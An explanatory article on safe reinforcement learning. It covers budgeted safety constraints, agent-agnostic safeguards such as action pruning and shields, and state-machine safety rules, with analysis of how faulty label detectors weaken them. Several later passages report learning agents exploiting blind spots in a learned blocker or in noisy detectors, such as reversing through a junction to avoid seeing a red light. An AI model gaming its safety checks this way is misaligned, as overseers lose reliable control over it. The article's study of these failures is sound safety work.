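# Model-agnostic meta-learning for safe reinforcement learning: hand-written safeguards that work with different agents

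## Learning agents, safe exploration and learning across tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the errors from doing damage. One approach is for a person to write a safety rule in everyday terms, such as "no lava until you have built a bridge", and attach it to the program from outside. A safeguard is a mechanism outside the learner that checks its behaviour against such a rule and acts on the result. If the safeguard doesn't rely on how the program works inside, the same one should work with many different programs.

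### A learner on a six-square grid

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Take an environment of six squares:

| A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Lava | Goal |

At each step the agent observes a state, which here is the square it stands on, and chooses an action: north, south, east or west. A move off the edge leaves it where it was. After the move the agent observes its new state and receives a number, the reward. Reaching Goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from beginning to end), entering Lava gives −1, and every other move gives 0. In this toy version lava doesn't stop the agent, so the agent can walk through it and out the other side.

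A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. In the simplest grid, every transition probability is 0 or 1. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid in which the agent moves in its chosen direction 95% of the time and in a random direction the other 5%. If the random direction is equally likely to be any of the four, an agent on B that chooses east has a 1.25% chance of moving south into the lava. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

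The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a toy problem the policy can be a table, and in a realistic one it is usually a neural network. Comparing two policies takes a single number for each, and the usual choice is the expected discounted return. A discount factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, and the value of a state s under a policy is

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

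where r₀ is the reward for the first move from s, r₁ the reward for the second, and E an average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. Set γ to 0.9 and ignore slipping. The detour (north, east, east, south) reaches Goal on the fourth move, so under that policy Start has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729. The shortcut through the lava reaches Goal on the second move and comes to −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. An optimal policy, meaning one with the highest value, takes the detour.

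That outcome depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, the shortcut is worth 0.8, so the best policy walks through the lava every time. The break-even penalty is 0.171. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safe learning, describes the same problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the better policy.

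### Why trial and error is a safety problem

The agent starts out knowing none of these numbers. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every move it shifts the estimate towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In this example, every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The estimate for "east from Start" stays at 0 until the agent tries that move. The agent learns that the lava is bad by entering it, which brings a reward of −1 and lowers the estimate to −0.5.

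The agent also learns less from the experience than a person would. Moving south from B leads into the same lava, but the agent's estimate for that move is still 0, and a table-based agent has to enter the lava again from B to correct it. A neural network may or may not generalise from one case to the other.

Mistakes during exploration are harmless on a toy grid, but they can injure people in a factory. OpenAI gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble widgets, which might flail at random early in training and hit people working nearby. Developers usually avoid this problem by training in simulators. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected relying on simulators to become harder as agents take on tasks that involve people, whom simulators model poorly.

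Safe exploration means keeping harm low while the agent is still learning. An agent can do a lot of harm during training and still end up with a safe final policy. On 18 simulated robot tasks, Ray and colleagues measured how far the final policy exceeded a set limit on unsafe events, such as running into obstacles. They also measured the average number of unsafe events per step over the whole of training. They scaled each measure so that PPO, a widely used algorithm with no safety constraint, scored 1.

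A version of PPO that keeps adjusting its penalty to meet the budget scored 0.026 on the first measure and 0.245 on the second. Its final policy exceeded the budget only slightly, but during training it still incurred cost at about a quarter of the unconstrained rate. Part of the gap arises because the first measure ignores cost within the budget, while the second counts all of it. This caution also reduced the return to 0.24 of PPO's. Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to enforce the constraint at every update, kept 0.784 of PPO's return but scored 0.593 and 0.646 on the two safety measures.

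An agent whose only information about danger is a signal that a failure has just occurred must fail a few times during training, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their method trains a second estimator, a "safety critic", to overestimate the probability of failure, and the agent redraws any action that the critic rates as too risky. Across five simulated robot domains, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, but did not come close to eliminating them.

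To avoid every constraint violation while learning, an agent needs some knowledge of what is safe before it starts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that a learner can avoid violations entirely, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if it starts with a policy it knows to be strictly safe. If it knows only that such a policy exists, they guarantee a bounded amount of violation instead. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, also start with a policy that stays in safe states, which they either build by hand or fit to recordings of safe behaviour. This policy need not perform well, but it must be safe and random enough to explore.

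A whole safe policy is hard to write in advance because it has to cover every state the agent might reach. Lim and colleagues concede that writing one by hand becomes impractical in complex environments. A rule such as "stay out of the lava" requires far less knowledge, because it specifies only what to avoid and leaves the agent to work out how.

### Safety as a budget

The standard formal treatment of safety in this field is the constrained Markov decision process. It takes harm out of the reward and counts it separately, as a cost c. The agent then has to solve

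maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is a budget that a person sets. On the grid, c would be 1 for a move into the lava and 0 otherwise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) uses a version without discounting, in which the constraint is simply a cap on the expected number of visits to a set of dangerous states.

This formulation lets the designer choose an acceptable amount of harm instead of guessing an exchange rate between harm and reward. In the car example, a person would set the tolerable collision rate and the algorithm would raise the fine until the car met it. When the transition probabilities are known, the problem is also convenient to compute because it becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with well-understood solution methods.

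But the budget limits only the average cost. In the earlier grid without slipping, suppose that entering the lava counts as a cost but doesn't affect reward, and that the budget allows 0.1 expected lava visits per episode. The shortcut through the lava now returns 0.9 and the detour 0.729, so the best permitted policy takes the shortcut in one episode out of ten and the detour in the rest, for a value of about 0.746. If entering the lava ruins the robot, this policy ruins one robot in ten while satisfying the constraint exactly.

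Expected cost also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred, so a budget on expected cost can't distinguish them, but a chance constraint can. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies problems in which the total cost of an episode must stay below a threshold d with probability at least 1 − δ. With d at 10 and δ at 0.005, the first policy meets the constraint and the second violates it. Such problems are harder to optimise, because the constraint depends on the whole course of an episode and the set of acceptable policies can be non-convex. The constraint also doesn't limit how high the cost can be in the episodes that exceed d.

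*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and requires the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be zero, because expected-cost budgets can permit rare catastrophes on single runs. Only some environments allow this, and the paper assumes that every episode begins in a state from which some policy can stay safe forever. The slippery grid has no such starting state, because Start touches the lava and any move from it may slide the wrong way. Even the careful detour enters the lava in about 2.6% of episodes.

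Another weakness is that the constraint applies only to the policy the agent ends up with, not to how it behaves while searching for one. *Curriculum Induction* and Omi and colleagues both object that the usual algorithms exceed the budget during training before they find a policy that stays within it.

### From one task to the next

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", means training an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new, related one from little experience. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, describe two main approaches. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) searches for initial network parameters from which a few updates are enough to learn a new task. Other methods infer the current task from recent experience and make the policy depend on it. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning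 with Provable Test-Time Safety*, explain that meta-learning might help with safety because the agent can train freely on practice tasks and has to respect the constraints only on the real one. Ray and colleagues conjectured that prohibitions would transfer from one task to another better than rewards do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

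Whether an agent's caution carries over to a new task depends on the form it takes. The Q-learner on the six-square grid stores its caution as low estimates for particular moves from particular squares. If the lava moves one square to the left, those estimates discourage the wrong moves. Caution tied to the lava itself, wherever it is, would still apply.

This suggests dividing the work between a person and the agent. The person writes down which sequences of events are forbidden, using labels such as "lava" and "bridge", and a small state machine tracks whether the rule still holds. The agent learns everything else, including where things are, what its moves do and how to reach the goal. The person doesn't need a map of the grid or any knowledge of the agent's network, but something must recognise lava when the agent meets it. In October 2024, Omi and colleagues at the University of Washington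 and Microsoft Research proposed Progressive Safeguarded Learning, a method based on this division. It trains an agent on a sequence of such rules, starting with prohibitions without exceptions and moving on to rules with exceptions, and tries to transfer the caution learned under each rule to the next.

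## What it means for a safeguard not to depend on the agent

Omi and colleagues call their method "model-agnostic" without defining the term, which researchers use in several ways. "Model" can mean the network that learns, or a description of the environment it learns in. "Agnostic" can mean that a method works with many kinds of network, or that it doesn't use the agent's internal workings.

### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

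In meta-learning, the term "model-agnostic" goes back to *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which introduced MAML. This algorithm works with any model that learns by gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. MAML requires only that the model has a list of parameters and that the error varies smoothly enough with them. That covers most kinds of neural network, and tasks from image classification to reinforcement learning. But MAML has to read and overwrite the agent's parameters, so someone without access to them can't use it.

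"Model-agnostic" can also be read to mean that a method needs no dynamics model, which is a description of how actions change the state. The usual term for this is "model-free". *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model-free safeguard that learns from experience to estimate future costs and uses the estimates to adjust the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. The safeguard doesn't have to be given transition probabilities, but it does need the agent's action probabilities, which an agent that outputs only its chosen action doesn't provide.

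In its remaining sense, "model-agnostic" means that a method treats the learner as a black box. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term this way for methods that explain a model's predictions without relying on its internal workings, which leaves developers free to use any model. For a safeguard, the black box is the agent, which takes in states and rewards and outputs actions. "Agent-agnostic" is a clearer name for this property.

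A safeguard can be agent-agnostic and still need a detailed dynamics model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a software library that puts shields around standard learning agents. A shield is a safeguard computed from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. TempestPy's "post-shield" checks each action the agent chooses and replaces it if the risk is too high, so it needs only the action from the agent. But the user has to supply the environment model in a specialised language. The library also offers a "pre-shield", which gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. The pre-shield isn't fully agent-agnostic, because it works only with learning algorithms that can accept such a list.

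The term "black box" is also ambiguous. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), it refers to the environment, and the method infers a model of that environment from experience.

Omi and colleagues compare their method with earlier work in a table that has separate columns for "unknown dynamics" and "model agnostic", so by "model agnostic" they must mean more than doing without a dynamics model. Their claims require different meanings of the term, because learning in an unknown environment requires a method with no dynamics model, while using the same kind of safeguard on a grid, a video game and a language model requires one that does not depend on the agent. The safeguard itself meets the second requirement, since it reads labels and sets rewards, and neither requires knowledge of the agent's network.

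The transfer of caution between rules depends on the agent, because Omi and colleagues' algorithm has to read and change the agent's internals, as MAML does. When the state machine first enters a memory state, the algorithm moves the network parameters for that state part of the way towards those of the preceding state. In the version for small problems, it fills in new Q estimates by averaging those from earlier memory states.

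### A program between the agent and the environment

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines the black-box condition exactly. It treats the agent as a function L that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. L may have a memory and may act at random. A protocol program P takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output, so it can interact with the environment in the agent's place. P can call the agent, and it can also consult a human adviser or run code that the human wrote in advance.

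The program has three channels through which to influence learning:

- the states the agent sees
- the actions that reach the environment
- the rewards the agent receives

It may alter one or more of these. The human has no other access to the agent, so their advice can't depend on knowing its learning algorithm, its settings or how it represents the world.

Many familiar techniques fit within these limits. A program can connect the agent to a simulator until the human judges it ready, then switch it to the real environment. It can also add a bonus to the reward, or replace a confusing state description with a simpler one. The state machine in Progressive Safeguarded Learning uses two of the channels by changing the reward and adding its own memory state to what the agent observes.

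### Blocking an action step by step

Abel and colleagues use all three channels in a procedure they call action pruning, which stops the agent from ever carrying out certain actions in certain states:

1. The environment sends a state and a reward. The program passes them to the agent, which proposes an action.
2. The program checks whether that action is forbidden in that state. If it's allowed, the program sends it to the environment and the step is over.
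3. If it's forbidden, the program sends nothing to the environment. It shows the agent the same state again, along with a large negative reward.
4. The agent proposes another action, and the program goes back to the check.

The Q-learner on the six-square grid has a learning rate of 0.5, and all its estimates begin at 0. From Start, it proposes moving east, into the lava. The program blocks the move and returns Start as the agent's current square, with a reward of −1. The estimate for "east from Start" falls to −0.5, as it would have if the agent had entered the lava. The agent receives no signal that the program intervened, so its experience is the same as in an environment where moving east from Start gives a reward of −1 and leaves it in place.

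The loop ends only when the agent proposes an allowed action. A Q-learner eventually does so because each penalty lowers its estimate of the forbidden action's value, but a fixed policy that always proposes the same forbidden action would stay in the loop forever. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an alternative in which the human specifies a safe action for the program to send instead.

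To block the move east, the program must also predict that east leads to lava. This requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics, even if that knowledge comes from a person and covers only one step. A safeguard that only changes the reward can do so after the agent has entered the lava.

### How accurate the designer has to be

A person who blocks actions may block good ones by mistake. Abel and colleagues worked out how to avoid this when the designer has a rough idea of what each action is worth. Let Q\*(s, a) be the true value that Q-learning tries to estimate, and let Q_H(s, a) be the designer's estimate. Suppose no estimate is off by more than β. The program keeps an action only if

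Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

In other words, it blocks everything whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate.

The best action always passes this test. Its estimate can be at most β too low, and any other action's estimate can be at most β too high. Since no other action is truly better, the best action's estimate can't be more than 2β below the highest one.

A surviving action also can't be very bad, because its true value is at most 4β below that of the best action. Its estimate is at most 2β below the highest estimate, and so at most 2β below the best action's estimate. The best action's estimate is at most β below its true value, so the survivor's estimate is at most 3β below that true value. The survivor's estimate may also be up to β too high, which gives 4β.

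Here is how this works at Start on the six-square grid, with a discount factor of 0.9, no slipping, and made-up estimates that are all within β = 0.1 of the truth:

| Move from Start | True value | Designer's estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North (the detour) | 0.729 | 0.65 | Kept |
| West or south (into the wall) | 0.656 | 0.70 | Kept |
| East (into the lava) | −0.1 | 0 | Blocked |

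The cutoff is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The designer wrongly believes that walking into the wall is better than taking the detour, but the cutoff still doesn't rule out the detour.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the value of the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below the optimum, which is a stronger claim than this proof allows. The table gives a counterexample. Each move into the wall lowers the value by only 0.073, well within the limit of 0.4. But an agent that walks into the wall forever never reaches Goal, so its return is 0, which is 0.729 below the optimum.

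Small losses add up when the agent repeats them. Singh and Yee (1994) analysed this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* for agents that always take the action with the highest estimate, and their argument carries over to pruning. Let D be the largest shortfall from any state. An action that survives pruning loses at most 4β, and the shortfall from the next state is at most D, discounted by γ. So D ≤ 4β + γD, which gives D ≤ 4β/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the bound is 40β, compared with 4β for a single action.

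The designer also needs fairly good estimates. On this grid the lava move is 0.829 worse than the detour, so pruning is certain to block it only if β is below about 0.2. The designer can't check β directly, because measuring the error requires the true values. Singh and Yee acknowledge the same difficulty with their own bound.

Even with perfect estimates, the guarantee concerns return, not safety. If the penalty for lava is so small that the best policy is to take the shortcut through lava, a procedure that never blocks an optimal action must allow it. A written rule against lava would block the shortcut whatever the penalty.

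### The 2017 experiments

Abel and colleagues tested pruning on two small problems. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong. They added a speed limit by giving the agent a large negative reward whenever its paddle moved too fast. The agent learned with an open-source version of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), then a state-of-the-art algorithm. A short program, rather than a human, blocked any action that would break the speed limit.

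They ran 16 trials of about 400,000 actions each. By the end, the unassisted agent had learned to avoid high speeds and performed almost as well as the assisted one, but its total return over the run was about five times worse. That gap is unsurprising, since the assisted agent could never make the damaging mistake. It is more informative that the blocked moves didn't seem to interfere with TRPO's learning, even though they must have appeared in its data as odd behaviour by the environment.

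The other problem, Taxi, is a better test of whether pruning is agent-agnostic, because Abel and colleagues tried it with two very different learners, Q-learning and R-MAX. R-MAX builds a model of the environment and treats anything it hasn't tried enough as highly rewarding. In Taxi, a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid has to pick up a passenger and deliver them. The program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger in the wrong place, with a penalty of 0.01.

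Pruning helped both agents, but it helped R-MAX much more, probably because R-MAX tries to explore everything and pruning leaves far less to explore. With pruning, R-MAX effectively solved the task after a few episodes. If the taxi can drop its passenger on any square, there are about 10,000 combinations of taxi and passenger positions. Blocking wrong drop-offs reduces this to about 200, because the passenger is then either at the pick-up point or in the taxi. This experiment tested learning speed rather than safety.

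In both problems a few lines of code could recognise a forbidden action. Saunders and colleagues replaced the code with a neural network that learned to imitate a human overseer's decisions. Such a blocker can be attached to any agent, but its reliability may still depend on what the agent does, because it learns from the situations one agent gets into and another agent may get into different ones. The same agent can also get into new situations as it learns. In the game Road Runner, after 16 million frames, the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where an early version of the blocker failed to recognise danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

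### What it costs to know nothing about the agent

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has disadvantages. An agent that isn't designed for the protocol can't ask the human informative questions and has no model of how the human arrives at the advice. The human also can't tailor the advice to the agent without knowing what it already knows, how it explores or how it learns.

In the six-square grid, someone who knew that the agent was a table of estimates could lower the entry for every move into the lava before training began. A protocol program can only penalise each of these moves separately, after the agent proposes it.

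They argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because researchers working on a hard problem tend to try many algorithms with important structural differences, and adapting an advice method to each one takes substantial effort. This is a good reason during development. It's weaker for a finished product with a single agent that its makers understand well, because they could use that knowledge.

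### Agents, environments and rules

A safeguard that works with any agent can still be limited in other ways. A post-shield from Pranger and Könighofer's library can check the actions of any learning algorithm, but it uses risks computed for one safety rule in a model of one environment. If the environment's dynamics or the rule changes, someone has to compute the shield again.

Other safeguards work in many environments but with only one agent. *Agile But Safe* (2024) presents a system for legged robots that run fast among obstacles. The system learns to predict when a particular running policy is about to fail. It uses a reduced set of observations so that the predictions generalise, but they apply only to that policy. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) point out in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* that the safety controller needs retraining whenever someone fine-tunes the policy.

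A single agent can also handle many rules. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) train a policy to follow rules it has never seen, as long as they are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One such rule is "avoid a until you reach b". Their method breaks each rule into subgoals, each with something to reach and things to avoid, and the policy pursues them one at a time. But this ability is in the policy's network, so a different agent would need its own training. A policy trained to steer in one environment also isn't guaranteed to steer safely in another with different dynamics.

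A safeguard can be general in two of these ways but not the third. Lin and colleagues built a filter for a four-legged robot that overrides its controller when a collision is near. They used it with learned controllers, conventional ones and a human operator who was trying to crash the robot, without giving the filter a map of the surroundings. But it enforces only one rule, avoiding collisions. A rule such as "no lava until you have built a bridge" also requires a record of what has happened.

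## Writing a safety rule as a state machine over labels

A finite-state machine can keep such a record. It is always in one of a fixed number of memory states, and a table determines which labels move it from one state to another. Omi and colleagues write every safety rule this way. Their main example is a grid based on the video game Minecraft, where the agent can build a bridge by collecting wood and taking it to a workbench. The rule forbids lava until the agent has collected wood and then visited the workbench.

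### The parts of the machine

At each step the machine reads the set of labels that hold in the agent's current state. That set may be empty or contain several labels. A safeguard has five parts:

- a finite set Q of memory states
- a start state q₀
- an input alphabet Σ, which contains every possible set of labels
- a transition function δ, which gives the next memory state for each memory state and label set
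- a set F of accepting states

An episode satisfies the rule if the machine is in an accepting state at the end.

Omi and colleagues' version also forbids contact with creepers, which are monsters in the game. Without creepers, the lava rule needs four memory states. The machine starts in No wood, and every state except Violation is accepting.

| Memory state | After "lava" | After "wood" | After "workbench" |
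| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wood | Violation | Wood | No wood |
| Wood | Violation | Wood | Bridge |
| Bridge | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

An empty label set leaves the machine in its current state. The designer must also decide what happens when several labels hold at once, such as when wood lies in lava. Here "lava" takes precedence unless the agent already has a bridge. Three labels can form eight different sets, so the full table has 32 entries. Omi and colleagues' most complicated rule uses six labels, which can form 64 sets. An "else" arrow keeps the diagram readable by covering every set without its own arrow.

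The sequence of label sets from an episode is a trace. Here is what the machine does with three of them:

- "wood, lava": No wood → Wood → Violation
- "wood, workbench, lava": No wood → Wood → Bridge → Bridge
- "workbench, wood, lava": No wood → No wood → Wood → Violation

In the last trace, the agent visited the workbench before it had any wood, so the visit doesn't count. All three traces can end on the same lava square, but only one satisfies the rule. A safety check that uses only the agent's current square can't express this rule.

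### Which memory states are violations

Omi and colleagues identify violations using a "rejecting sink component", a group of memory states in which the machine can get from any state to any other. The group contains no accepting state and isn't part of a larger group of connected states. They argue that once the machine enters such a group, the agent can no longer satisfy the rule.

The three conditions don't guarantee this, because they allow the machine to leave the group. Suppose the designer also wants the agent to build the bridge, and therefore makes Bridge the only accepting state. The No wood state is then a group of one that meets all three conditions. Under the definition as written, the agent is in violation before its first move, although it could still satisfy the rule by fetching wood and visiting the workbench.

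The definition must also require that no path leads from the group to an accepting state. It's simpler to define a violation state directly as any memory state from which the machine can't reach an accepting state. To find these states, the designer marks the accepting states, then marks every state with a transition into a marked state, and repeats until nothing changes. The states left unmarked are the violation states. This procedure uses only the machine, so the designer can run it before training starts.

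### Pairing the machine with the environment

Put the wood and the workbench on the six-square grid:

| A (wood) | B (workbench) | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Lava | Goal |

Now only forbidden entries into lava carry a penalty of 1. Without a bridge, the shortcut east from Start is worth −0.1, as in the earlier grid without slipping. If the agent has been to A and B and come back, the shortcut is worth 0.9. A Q-learner with one row of estimates per square has only one entry for "east from Start", so it can't represent both values.

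The solution is to treat the square and the memory state together as a single state. "Start, No wood" and "Start, Bridge" then have separate estimates. The next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, so the problem is a Markov decision process again and the usual algorithms apply. The probability of moving from the pair (s, q) to the pair (s′, q′) after action a is

P(s, a, s′) × Σ Λ(s′, l)

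where Λ(s′, l) is the probability of reading label set l in state s′. The sum is over the label sets that take the machine from q to q′. If the labels are certain, the sum is always 0 or 1.

Six squares and four memory states make 24 pairs, of which only 15 can occur. For example, the agent can't be on C while the machine is in the No wood state, because every route to C goes through the wood or the lava. In a video game where the state is a camera image, nobody could list all the pairs.

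A program can run the safety rule without building the full process that pairs environment states with memory states. It only has to store the current memory state and look up one table entry after each move, which is why Omi and colleagues call the paired process "fictitious". The program also doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities. But the agent has more to learn, because its experience in one memory state doesn't automatically improve its estimates in another.

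### Temporal logic and reward machines

Hasanbeig, joint lead author on the Progressive Safeguards paper, had worked with Abate and Kroening on logical rules for learning agents since *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In this line of work, a person writes a formula in linear temporal logic, and software translates it into a state machine. The formulas combine labels with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The lava rule becomes "no lava until there is wood and, from then on, no lava until there is a workbench".

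The standard "until" also requires the second event to happen eventually. An agent that always avoids lava but never builds a bridge would break this formula. A designer who only wants to forbid lava needs the weaker "until", which doesn't have this requirement.

Temporal logic describes infinite sequences, so these methods use Büchi automata, machines that accept a sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often. They can express goals such as "keep returning to the charger forever". Omi and colleagues' simpler machine handles only finite episodes. This limit matters little for prohibitions, because breaking one always takes a finite number of steps.

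Pairing the machine with the environment also comes from this earlier work. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) explains that reading labels is enough to track the machine's state without building the paired process. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) rewards the agent so that maximizing reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. In those methods the formula describes a whole task, whereas a safeguard describes only what is forbidden, and the environment's own reward defines the goal.

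A closely related idea is the reward machine, which Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) describe in *Reward Machines* as a state machine that specifies a reward function and shows its structure to the agent. Learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box, but a person normally has to program it, so there is little reason to hide the code from the agent.

An agent with this access can learn more from each move. If it enters lava while the machine is in No wood, it can work out from the table that the same move would have been allowed in Bridge, and update its estimates for both memory states. But this works only with algorithms that can learn from experience their own policy didn't produce, so an agent-agnostic safeguard can't rely on it. Q-learning can learn this way, but PPO, the algorithm in Ray and colleagues' comparison, is designed to learn from its current policy's own moves.

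A finite-state machine can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but its memory is limited, so it can't count without limit. A rule such as "never cross lava more times than you have collected planks" needs a separate state for each possible number of spare planks, so the designer would have to set a maximum.

### Following rules the agent has never seen

A safeguard can start checking a new rule immediately, but the agent may not know how to follow it. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a set of benchmarks for temporal logic tasks, points out that the standard approach learns a separate policy for each rule. Recent research has tried to train a single policy that can follow new rules without further training.

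In 2025, Guo and colleagues tested their method, which pursues one subgoal at a time, on 16 complex rules. The agent had trained only on individual subgoals, but it satisfied each rule in 93% to 100% of runs and broke the rule in at most 2%. Their method treats the things to avoid as hard constraints, whereas the four earlier methods they tested don't model safety separately.

The same group then built a larger benchmark. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compare five methods on rules like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. These are the results for a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones:

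| Method | Success, familiar rules | Success, unfamiliar rules | Violations, familiar rules | Violations, unfamiliar rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 21% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 9% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 6% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 9% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL (one subgoal at a time) | 98% | 96% | 1% | 1% |

In the remaining runs, the agent ran out of time. LTL2Action feeds the structure of the whole formula into the policy network, and RAD-embeddings feeds in an encoding of the state machine. Both do much worse when the structure is new. GenZ-LTL's network receives only the current subgoal, which looks much the same whichever rule it comes from.

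The gap was also large on tasks that run indefinitely, which were cut off at a maximum length. Across eight combinations of task and environment, GenZ-LTL broke the rule in 0% to 5% of runs, compared with 3% to 37% for DeepLTL and 18% to 56% for GCRL-LTL.

All these results depend on a simulator that supplies the correct labels at every step. The new rules also combine familiar labels, and Guo and colleagues list adapting to unfamiliar ones as an open problem. A hand-written safeguard has a similar limitation, because adding "acid" to a rule is easy, but the rule works only if something can recognise acid.

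### What happens when a label is wrong

Omi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing about the unsafe elements in advance, such as whether they can be detected. The function Λ allows for uncertain labels, but the state machine still reads one set of labels at each step and changes state based on it. It therefore checks the rule against the detector's output, which may be wrong.

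Small error rates add up over an episode. If a detector misses lava 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 50 encounters is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Suppose the agent has wood, and on each step the detector has a 1% chance of reporting a workbench that isn't there. The chance of at least one false report in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. One false report moves the machine to Bridge, where it stays. The agent can then enter lava without a bridge any number of times, even if the detector makes no further mistakes.

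The damage therefore depends on what the machine does with each error:

| Error | Immediate effect | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses lava | One violation goes unrecorded | Until the next correct reading of lava |
| Reports lava that isn't there | The machine records a false violation | The rest of the episode |
| Misses the workbench | Lava stays forbidden | Until the next correct reading of the workbench |
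| Reports a workbench that isn't there | Lava becomes allowed without a bridge | The rest of the episode |

The table is for an agent that has wood but no bridge. The chance of wrongly allowing lava stays below 1% over 50 steps only if the detector falsely reports a workbench on no more than about one step in 5,000.

Even an accurate detector is often wrong when it reports something rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. If the agent is equally likely to be anywhere, 200 out of 10,800 readings come from coffee squares, and the sensor detects coffee in 198 of them. It also gives 106 false alarms on the other squares, so only 65% of its coffee reports are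 correct. For a single workbench on the same grid, the figure would be 48%.

A designer could add a memory state so that lava becomes allowed only after two workbench reports in a row. If the errors are independent, this reduces the risk of wrongly allowing lava over 50 steps from 40% to about 0.5%. But if the detector mistakes a particular brown crate for a workbench, it will probably make the same mistake on the next step, so requiring a second report would barely reduce the risk.

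### Errors that aren't independent

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem. A program can keep a probability for each memory state instead of committing to one, and update all the probabilities after every reading. This handles uncertainty better, but the usual update treats each reading as new evidence.

One of the paper's examples is a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. When it digs at a spot that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold, the program gives a 30% probability that the robot has gold. After a second dig there, this rises to 51%, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true probability is still 30%, because either every dig there yields gold or none does. The trained agent learned to dig repeatedly in the same place and then head for the depot.

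The same thing happened in a simulated house where an agent had to finish three chores before leaving. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the agent couldn't check from outside the kitchen. The program counted this as a new one-in-three chance at every step, so after ten steps it calculated that each chore was 98% likely to be done. The agent wandered outside the kitchen and never went in.

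Some mistakes can't be corrected later. Suppose a robot crosses a dark patch that has a 50% chance of being lava, so the program gives Violation a probability of 50%. A few steps later, the robot sees clearly that the patch was brick. No transition leads out of Violation, so the probability can't go back down. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that this kind of update can give the wrong answer when the agent can't observe everything, however good the detector is.

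The agent's behaviour also affects how often the detector is wrong. In another test, a car with only a forward-facing camera had to pass a traffic light. When the car reversed through the junction, the light was out of the camera's view, and the detector predicted no violation because the light was usually not red. An agent that treated these predictions as fact learned to reverse through the junction, sometimes on red.

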